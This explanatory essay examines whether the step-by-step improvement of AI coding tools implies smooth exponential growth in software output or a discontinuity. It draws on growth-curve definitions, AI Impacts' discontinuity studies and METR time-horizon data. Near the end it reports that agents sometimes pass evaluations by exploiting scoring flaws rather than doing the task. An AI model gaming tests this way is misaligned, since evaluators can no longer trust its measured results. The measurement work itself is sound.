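# Does gradual progress in AI coding tools imply smooth exponential growth in software output, or a discontinuity?

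## AI coding tools since 2020 and what is inferred from them

AI coding tools use large language models, which are trained to continue text, to write, change and test computer code. Since 2020, companies have released a long series of these tools, from products that finish a line of code to products that take on a job and return the result. Each seemed somewhat better than the one before, and some people infer that developers' output of software will grow smoothly and exponentially. Others look at the same series and expect output to break from its earlier trend. Both forecasts use a trend in what the tools can do to predict a trend in what people will produce with them.

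The series consists of tool launches, meaning the publication of new AI coding products or models. A launch is different from a release, which to programmers means a finished version of software that its developers make available to users.

### From GPT-3 to agents

In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside programmers access to its large language model GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) presented it as a general "text in, text out" service for almost any task in English. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) observed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, although nobody had trained it to do so. They further trained GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The resulting model, Codex, could write short functions that passed tests.

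On 29 June 2021, GitHub (2021) opened Copilot, which used a version of Codex, to a limited number of users. Copilot suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. Six weeks later, OpenAI (2021) offered businesses and developers a private test of an improved Codex, which could turn simple English commands into code that operated other software.

Chat assistants followed with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers used it to explain unfamiliar code, find errors and draft snippets, which they copied into their own files. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, dates the next change to September 2023, when Copilot and Cursor, a competing code editor, built chat into the editor and gave the chatbot direct access to a project's entire codebase.

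Early in 2025 the tools became agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal instead of returning a single answer. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic previewed in February, could search a codebase, edit files, run tests and save the changes. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* stressed that the developer stayed "in the loop at every step". The agents that followed in May needed less supervision while they worked. OpenAI reused the name Codex for a service that ran many tasks at once on remote machines, each taking 1 to 30 minutes, and proposed changes for a person to check. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) still called manual review of all the code "essential". Three days later GitHub (2025) previewed an agent to which developers could assign an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, as they would to a colleague.

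Demirer and colleagues divide AI coding tools into three generations. The first is autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. The second is the interactive agent, which edits files while the developer watches and approves. The third is the autonomous agent, which completes an assigned task alone and then submits its proposed changes. Chat assistants are not a separate generation, because people use them for so much besides code that their effect on coding is hard to isolate. The distinction between the two kinds of agent has since become less clear, because Claude Code and the newer Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the developer assigns and how closely she supervises it.

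Since then the tasks have grown longer. Ethan Mollick, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, described Anthropic's model Claude Fable working unattended for nine hours on software projects that he thought would have taken a team more than a week. Playtech's *Claude Code, Codex și Google Antigravity, puse la aceeași probă* reports that in November 2026 a journalist gave the same prompt to all three tools, and each built a working browser extension for taking and editing screenshots. The same week, OpenAI let its agents build and test an app on a second computer while the developer kept coding on the first. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported this feature alongside the launch of Claude Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 immediately ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence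 Index, a general scorecard for AI models, with 65 points.

### How developers make software

"Software output" can mean several things because software passes through several stages before it reaches users. A developer writes lines of code in files. After completing a set of related changes, she saves them together, with a short description, as a commit. Anyone on the project can later undo a commit, which makes it the basic unit of record-keeping.

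Several people usually work on a project in parallel, each on a separate copy of the code called a branch. A developer who has finished a piece of work opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her changes into the main version. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections, and accept or reject it. A repository stores the project's files and their history, and one developer may contribute to many repositories. From time to time the team packages the project as a release, with a version number and a list of changes. For software in app marketplaces, downloads and ratings give a rough count of how many people use it.

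Output can easily grow at one stage without growing at the others. An agent that writes a thousand lines where a hundred would do increases output tenfold at the first stage but adds nothing at later ones. A new app with no users adds to the count of releases but not to use. A trend in software output over time therefore means little unless the stage is specified.

The three generations of tools also help at different stages. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete speeds up only the writing of lines. Interactive agents write lines and whole files for the developer to approve, and they help with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising changes. Autonomous agents produce commits and pull requests themselves. In the scheme, people still turn pull requests into projects and projects into releases, though the researchers allow that future tools might take over more of the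 process.

### The inference and its rival

The forecast of smooth growth is rarely written out as an argument. It needs three premises:

1. The tool launches were incremental: each tool improved modestly on the one before.
2. Capability rose exponentially through these launches, that is, by a constant percentage per period.
3. Software output follows capability.

From these it concludes that software output will rise on a smooth exponential.

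In Mollick's version of premise 2, AI progress is smooth but seems to come in leaps because "we keep experiencing a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks". But in the same essay he also describes several measures of AI work as rising at a "better than exponential rate", which would mean that the doubling time is shrinking rather than constant. Mollick adds that on an exponential, each change over a fixed window is larger than the previous one. This is also true of the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16), whose percentage growth keeps falling, so the feeling that every year brings more than the last isn't enough to distinguish between these curves.

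He writes about capability and the institutions that struggle to keep pace with it. A forecast about software also needs premise 3, which requires more than a general connection between better tools and more software. Suppose capability doubles every year and each doubling adds 10% to output. Output then grows by 10% a year, far more slowly than capability but still exponentially. Now suppose the first doubling adds 20%, the next 10%, and the one after that 5%, with the gains continuing to shrink because the people who review the code fall further behind. Capability follows the same curve as before, but output levels off. The inference therefore requires a steady pass-through, meaning that the share of a gain that carries over from one stage to the next stays constant.

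The opposing inference is that small improvements in the tools can still cause a discontinuity in output if one of them crosses a threshold. When a tool does 95% of a job, a developer still has to do the rest, so the number of developers limits how many jobs get done. A tool that does the whole job removes that limit, and output could then break from its trend even though the last improvement was no bigger than the ones before.

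An early relative of this argument appeared in the year after the Copilot preview, in the online essay *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, which concerns progress in AI itself. Its arithmetic starts very small. Suppose one version of Copilot correctly completes 1% of code lines and makes developers about 1% more productive. Those developers include the people who build the next version, so it arrives sooner and completes more lines, and the gain feeds on itself. Compounding of this kind is still gradual. The break comes later in the story, when a tool becomes able to improve its own code without human help. (The author also saw reasons why code generation might stall first, among them a shortage of code to train on.)

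Readers of the essay disagreed about what Copilot's modest usefulness proved. One took it as evidence against any threshold, since a tool far below human ability was already speeding up human work. Another replied that the threshold might lie further on. A third disputed the arithmetic, arguing that the loop gains speed only if each new version costs less than 1% more to develop than the last, and that most programming has diminishing returns. The second reply is weak because it is hard to refute, since every year without a break is compatible with a break the next year.

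### Why a list of launches is not a measurement

Both camps cite the same list of launches, but the list can't decide between them, partly because of how companies time their launches. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic launched an upgrade of Claude. According to ForkLog, the two companies had picked the same day and hour, and Anthropic then moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. Both were about to run Super Bowl advertisements that Sunday, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* noted. GitHub introduced its autonomous agent at the Build developer conference within days of OpenAI's, and Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025) described it as a competitor to Codex. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had presented OpenAI's new models against a background of pressure from the Chinese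 company DeepSeek and from Anthropic. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A chart of launches would show a burst of progress in those ten days, but some of that burst is surely rivals responding to one another.

It is unclear which release date to use for a tool, and the choice affects the apparent pace of progress. GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021, but Demirer and colleagues date its launch to June 2022. Measured from GPT-3, the advance took one year by the first date and two by the second, which halves the apparent pace. Similarly, GitHub previewed its autonomous agent in May 2025 and extended it to all paying subscribers that September (*Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025).

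Names and version numbers are no better as a scale of progress. Anthropic went from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 because users were already calling an October update "3.6", as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison explained in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). "Codex" has been the name of a model that writes functions (2021), an agent that runs on the developer's own machine (April 2025) and an agent in the cloud (May 2025). A product's name also doesn't identify the model it runs on. In the browser-extension trial, for example, Antigravity used Gemini 3.8 Flash, by then one of Google's older models. Press descriptions don't provide a scale either. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports a leap in its headline but "a solid advance" in its first paragraph.

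The size of a step on the list can also mislead. Codex was a GPT model with extra training, which sounds incremental, but it solved 28.8% of the 164 short programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote as a test, at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI that had seen some code in training, solved 11.4%. A list of famous launches leaves GPT-J out, which makes the progress from GPT-3 to Codex look more abrupt than it was.

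The table below illustrates the general point using six real launches and three invented histories of capability, each starting at 1. In the first, capability rises by one unit a year. In the second, it doubles every year. In the third, it rises by one unit a year but jumps by 50 in May 2025.

| Launch | Date | Steady addition | Yearly doubling | Jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 service | June 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
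| Copilot preview | June 2021 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Code preview | February 2025 | 5.7 | 26 | 5.7 |
| Codex cloud agent | May 2025 | 5.9 | 30 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 7.4 | 85 | 57 |

Each tool beats the one before it in every column, so all three histories produce the same list. Adding more launches would not help tell the histories apart, because a list records the order and dates of the tools but not how much better each one is than the last.

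Testing premise 2 therefore requires repeated tests of the tools on a common scale and exact definitions of "smooth", "exponential" and "discontinuity". The history of other technologies, some of which also had long runs of modest precursors, can be used to test both premise 1 and the threshold argument. Premise 3 is the most important, and it can be assessed using the theory of bottlenecks, studies of what developers produced after they adopted each generation of tools, and counts of the software that people make and use. The three premises leave out a further step, that any increase in software shows up in the economy, which can be tested with figures on spending, revenue and productivity.

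## Smooth growth, a change of slope and a discontinuity

"Exponential" and "discontinuity" describe the shape of a series of numbers over time, though people arguing about AI coding tools often use them to mean "fast" and "surprising". The definitions below apply to both the capability trend, which tracks what the tools can do in tests, and the output trend, which tracks how much software is produced at a named stage such as commits or releases.

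### Five shapes of growth

Call the quantity y, its starting value y₀, and the number of years since the start t.

- Linear growth adds the same amount a every year: y = y₀ + at. The percentage rate falls as y gets larger.
- Exponential growth adds the same percentage g every year: y = y₀(1 + g)^t. The doubling time stays constant at ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the series is a straight line.
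- Exponential growth with a change of slope has rate g until year T and a different rate h from then on: y = y₀(1 + g)^T × (1 + h)^(t − T). The line on the logarithmic chart bends at T but has no gap.
- In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising. The standard example is the hyperbola y = y₀ / (1 − t/T), whose growth rate is proportional to its level. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity in year T, so no real series can follow it to the end.
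- A one-time jump multiplies the level by some factor J in year T and leaves the growth rate alone: y = J × y₀(1 + g)^t from year T onwards. The logarithmic chart shows two parallel lines with a gap between them.

The invented series below all start at 100.

| Shape | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Growth each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (adds 20) | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 20%, 17%, 14%, 13%, 11% |
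| Exponential (20%) | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 | 20% throughout |
| Change of slope (20%, then 50%) | 100 | 120 | 144 | 216 | 324 | 486 | 20%, 20%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Hyperbolic (T = 6) | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 100% |
| Jump (an extra doubling in year 3) | 100 | 120 | 144 | 346 | 415 | 498 | 20%, 20%, 140%, 20%, 20% |

These series are indistinguishable after one year. By year 5 the change of slope and the jump have reached almost the same level, 486 and 498, and only the years in between distinguish them. The difference matters for a forecast because in year 6 the series with the change of slope rises to 729, and the one with the jump only to 597.

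The table also shows that "smooth exponential growth" combines two claims, that the series has no break and that its percentage growth rate is constant. The hyperbola has no break, but its percentage growth rate is not constant.

### S-curves

Few things grow exponentially forever, and many follow an S-curve. The usual formula is the logistic, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and r sets the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost exactly exponential. It reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and growth then slows.

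Forecasters can learn very little about an S-curve's ceiling from early data. Two S-curves with ceilings of a thousand and a million look alike while both are still below ten. *empiricists vs extrapolators*, an opinion piece from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes an example from AI. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that an apparent exponential in the length of task that AI systems can complete was really an S-curve about to level off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic launched models that continued the exponential, which the piece treats as a refutation. The new models are evidence against a plateau at that date, but they don't rule out a later one, because an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the same points.

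A chain of S-curves can look like a single exponential over a long enough period. Suppose that a new generation of some technology arrives every five years and that each generation's contribution follows an S-curve with ten times the ceiling of the last. With r = 1.5, annual growth in the total of a long chain ranges from 23% to 109%, because growth slows while one generation matures and picks up when the next takes over. Over any five years, however, the total multiplies by ten, so on a logarithmic chart of half a century the line would look nearly straight.

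Growth may therefore be an S-curve within one generation and exponential across the chain of generations. The exponential lasts only as long as new generations keep arriving on schedule and each multiplies the ceiling. If one comes late, the total levels off until it arrives.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A definition of "discontinuity" needs a way to measure the size of a jump. The most developed definition comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a study of technological history by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their trends, as a baseline for judging whether AI will. The study defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what past trends would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived.

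For each new record in a series, the researchers estimate the earlier rate of progress, work out how many years the latest advance would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed:

- on a linear trend, size = (new level − last level) / a − years passed
- on an exponential trend, size = ln(new level / last level) / ln(1 + g) − years passed

In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology that has been improving by 2 units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large. Korzekwa (2020) gives a real case in *Description vs simulated prediction*. The record span of a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in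 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge exceeded the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at that pace.

To get these numbers, the researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. They call something a jump only if there are at least two earlier data points. When progress speeds up, they measure the first two faster points against the old rate and start a new trend at the third. They also exclude first appearances. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that any count going from zero to one represents infinitely many years of progress. By that rule, the first pull request from an autonomous agent does not count as a discontinuity in any interesting measure.

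By 2020 the group had collected about ninety suggestions and examined 38 trends. (*Discontinuous progress in history*, by Grace (2020), one of the researchers, gives 37 in its opening and 38 in its summary.) Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and there were 88 such discontinuities in all, 39 of them large. But many were in trends so sparse or noisy that a departure was not very surprising, so the researchers also judged whether each one was "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend.

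Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, jumps of this kind supplied about 14% of the total progress in a trend, so most progress arrived in other ways, even though the researchers had picked trends that looked jumpy. Total transatlantic bandwidth had no discontinuity of even ten years between 1956 and 2018, although optical fibre replaced copper in that period, as a chain of S-curves would describe.

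The unit of measurement has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take a one-time doubling on top of ordinary growth, and place it on four exponential trends:

| Growth before the jump | Years that a doubling is worth | Multiple needed for 10 years | Multiple needed for 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% a year | 139 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 2% a year | 35 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 20% a year | 3.8 | 6.2 | 83 million |
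| 100% a year | 1 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The same doubling is a large discontinuity on the slowest trend, a moderate one on the next, and not a discontinuity on the other two. The jump in the first table would be obvious on a chart, but it equals only 3.8 years of progress. In a real example, chess program ratings jumped in 2007 by an amount AI Impacts estimates at just over five years of progress, which is also too small to count as a moderate discontinuity.

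Measuring discontinuities in years makes some sense, because people plan in calendar years, and progress that arrives one year early gives them one year less to prepare, however large the multiple. But the thresholds suit bridges and ships better than software. If some capability of coding tools doubles every year, only a thousandfold leap would count as even a moderate discontinuity, so a finding of "no discontinuity" would rule out very little. For fast trends, the size of the jump, both in years and as a multiple of what the trend predicted, is more informative than whether it passes a threshold.

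### Continuous, fast and predictable

We can ask whether a growth path is continuous, whether it is fast and whether anyone could have predicted it, but answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Continuous growth can be steep. If software output grew by 30% every month, no month would depart from the trend, but output would multiply 23-fold in a year. Similarly, AI Impacts says that a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build their successors would not strictly be a discontinuity, though its effect on the people living through it could be much the same.

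A discontinuity can be followed by slow growth. The Great Eastern, which entered service in the late 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to Grace, nobody seems to have built a larger ship, on many measures, for about forty years afterward.

People most often confuse continuity with predictability. Korzekwa reports that the AI Impacts researchers had themselves been mixing up how progress happened in the past with what a forecaster could have predicted at the time. The ballistic missile, for example, cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous trend in transatlantic speed. But an unpowered missile has to travel very fast to get that far, and rockets had been improving faster than planes. Grace argues that someone who watched both trends could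 plausibly have forecast the jump. The 1987 superconductor was harder to predict, because physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and this material superconducted above 90.

Smooth trends can surprise people too. A growth rate can change without warning and without any jump in the level.

### How the verdict depends on the measurement

Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity can depend on the metric. The 1858 telegraph cable cut the time needed to send a short message across the Atlantic by as much as about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate would have. But it transmitted only 98 words in 16 hours, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a jump of some 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness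 of explosives.

GPT-3, the first entry in the list of tool launches, is ambiguous in the same way. Readers debated it in the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, an online essay about how common such jumps are. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the largest model four months earlier. On perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, it seemed to continue the existing trend. One reader pointed out that it might still have been a jump in a particular skill, such as writing code. Similarly, commits could jump without releases doing so.

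On a linear chart, every exponential eventually seems to shoot upwards. A logarithmic chart removes that illusion but can make a real doubling look like a small step. The calculated size of a jump also depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. The record bridge span grew by 3.8 metres a year up to 1929, but one could equally describe this as growth of about 1.1% a year. Measured against that exponential trend, the George Washington Bridge was about 55 years ahead, which makes it a moderate discontinuity instead of a large one.

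Warships are a more extreme case. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships had eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876, but a hyperbola fits the same ships with none. On that curve, the Great Eastern's discontinuity shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13. A faster-than-exponential curve can fit almost any late surge, so there is reason to be wary of fitting one afterwards.

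Whether a break shows up also depends on how often the series is measured. Someone who measured the invented series only in years 0 and 5 would calculate growth of 37% a year for the change of slope and 38% for the jump, and would see no break in either. Hourly data on almost anything, on the other hand, would be full of small jumps. AI Impacts ran into this problem with pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957, which kept getting further from Earth. Measured after one day, they were 35 years ahead of the trend in altitude, but Grace concedes that a different interval would have given a different number.

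The earlier trend is hard to establish from a short record. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is famous as a breakthrough, but AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in its error rate. That comparison used only two previous years of contest results. A long record can be divided into trends in different ways, which can change the number of discontinuities found. Land speed records contain four discontinuities of ten years or more if they are treated as several shorter trends, but none if they are treated as one linear trend.

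### A hard case: from 15% to 80% a year

If a series grew by 15% a year for a long time and then by 80% a year, with no single jump, many people would immediately call the change a discontinuity.

Suppose the series is at 100 when the rate changes and at 180 a year later. At the old rate that gain would have taken 4.2 years, so the series is 3.2 years ahead of its trend. The second year, measured from the first, puts it another 3.2 years ahead. Under AI Impacts' rule for faster growth, the researchers would then start a new trend, which the third year would match exactly. With yearly data, then, no point comes close to the ten-year threshold.

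Now suppose that someone records the same series only every four years, starting from the moment of change. The next reading is 1,050. At 15% a year that would have taken 16.8 years, and it took 4, so the measured discontinuity is 12.8 years and clears the bar. Nothing about the series has changed except how often someone looked at it. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a different test, which compares how long successive doublings take.)

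Under the definitions above, the series has a change of slope, with no jump in any month. The change is still important. After five years the series is at more than nine times the level that the old trend predicted, and the gap is still widening, so a firm that had planned on the old rate would have been badly wrong.

Such a series would count against both of the forecasts that people draw from the list of tool launches. It isn't one smooth exponential, because its growth rate more than quintupled, and it has no discontinuity in level. It could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, but it would take several more years of data to see whether the rate stays near 80% or keeps climbing. The same difficulty affects the breaks that analysts fit to real software series.

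The land speed record changed slope without a ten-year discontinuity on its long trend. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, progress increased ninetyfold, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. A change of slope and a discontinuity often occur together. In 1956 a British aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the airspeed record to 19 years ahead of its trend, and average progress increased from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. Grace suspects that in many such cases the change in the growth rate is more basic, and the discontinuity is just the first point of the new growth rate.

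### Objections to the measure

The AI Impacts investigation is open to criticism because it relied on judgement. Researchers chose the earlier trend by eye, generally without searching for a better-fitting curve, and a researcher decided which jumps were robust. Grace accepts this, and says she corrected so many errors that more must remain. She replies that the question concerns very large effects, which small errors seldom change. She would not have been surprised if more work had changed the list of ten events by one or two, but would have been if it had gained or lost more than three. Her reply is convincing for nuclear weapons, because no plausible choice of curve would remove a 7,000-year jump, but weaker for the Great Eastern, whose place on the list depends on the curve.

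The choice of cases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a base rate. AI Impacts searched for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, using social media appeals, a bounty and an image search for abrupt graphs. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and the group treats this figure as something like an upper bound for technological trends in general.

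*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a fairer sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It classes 12 of them, or 24%, as having had a "big" discontinuity, with a guess that about a third of these would survive closer study, which leaves 8%. Most of these verdicts came from quickly reading an encyclopedia entry, and the essay acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. Of the eight technologies that AI Impacts had also investigated, more thoroughly, the essay listed seven as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. These figures fit the view that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. They are too rough to give a probability for any one technology, let alone for a particular measure of software output over a few years.

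Another critic, commenting on the same essay, thought the exercise was close to useless for judging the risks of a technology. He argued that with enough hindsight and archives, one can find some variable that rose continuously before almost any upheaval, and that it hardly matters if a few specialists saw the rise when everyone else was surprised. He proposed asking instead whether the effects were discontinuous for other large groups and the way they make decisions. The essay's writer replied that radar went through several gradually improving versions during the Second World War, but he had still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast and because German submarines became much less effective after its deployment. The measure can still describe a trend, but the exchange shows that a continuous trend on a specialist's chart is poor evidence that the people affected will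 have time to adapt.

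## Whether the tools have improved along a smooth curve

The forecast of smooth growth in software output assumes that the tools' capability has risen on a single exponential. The best-known test of that assumption comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but they seem to have grown faster since about 2024, and by early 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure their horizons precisely.

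### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, describes the procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timing, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
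2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which that curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their launch dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58, so each doubling in the length of a task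 cuts the odds of success by a third. If the curve held that far, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart based on it does not address reliability. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates probably have too. This is a reasonable defence of the doubling time, which the premise depends on, but it doesn't help a developer decide what she can safely hand over.

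METR uses human working time because it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with that horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also have no prior experience with each task, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and might take someone who knows the codebase much less.

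### One exponential or a change of slope

METR's 2025 paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year:

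| Models launched since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The first row of the new series borrows the old estimates for models before 2023.)

If growth followed a single exponential, all three rows would show about the same doubling time. The pattern fits either a change of slope around 2024 or faster-than-exponential growth throughout. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but its comparison included only models launched up to March 2025, which leaves out most of the fast period.

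The faster figures rest on few models, since METR re-estimated only 14. It gives a margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but not for the one since 2024. A rough calculation shows how much the result can depend on one model. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true figure were 170 minutes, the second doubling time would be 182 days and there would be no acceleration. If it were 729 minutes, the doubling time would be 76 days.

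The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper, although the models hadn't changed.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme slopes when fitting a curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported that the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction is less than six weeks of progress, so the correction matters less than the choice of tasks or starting year.

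Later estimates of the doubling time settled near four months. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) used METR's data as of October and found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. METR's January figure for the same period was almost identical, even though the October data included several newer models. If growth had still been speeding up, those models should have shortened the doubling time, but the correction and the imprecision of the latest points could have hidden a modest acceleration.

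There is no good theory of why the line should be straight. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* argues for a change of slope and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Companies could raise spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but can't do so once it is a large part. On this view, the years since 2024 are the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI, a research institute, has studied another source of progress, the improvements in algorithms and data that reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. One of its researchers guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Because these inputs are so poorly understood, we can't assume that the straight line will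 continue.

### Why the chart could not settle 2026

METR needs tasks that a model fails to estimate the model's horizon, and by February 2026 it was running out of them. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

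Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. Lee quoted David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The 80% chart had more room left, with Mythos Preview at about four hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. But the 80% points are also irregular. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, even though its 50% horizon was a record. Much of the rise at 80% therefore came in the next few months, though METR also changed its tasks during that time.

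Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent sometimes passes a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs, and its reviewers decide how to score them. A few of those decisions can change the result a lot when an agent's horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks. Suppose an agent passes 8 of the 10 longest tasks. The suite then has no tasks long enough to show where the agent's success rate falls to half. If reviewers rule that three of the passes were cheats, the agent has passed 5 of 10, and its horizon falls to about the length of those tasks.

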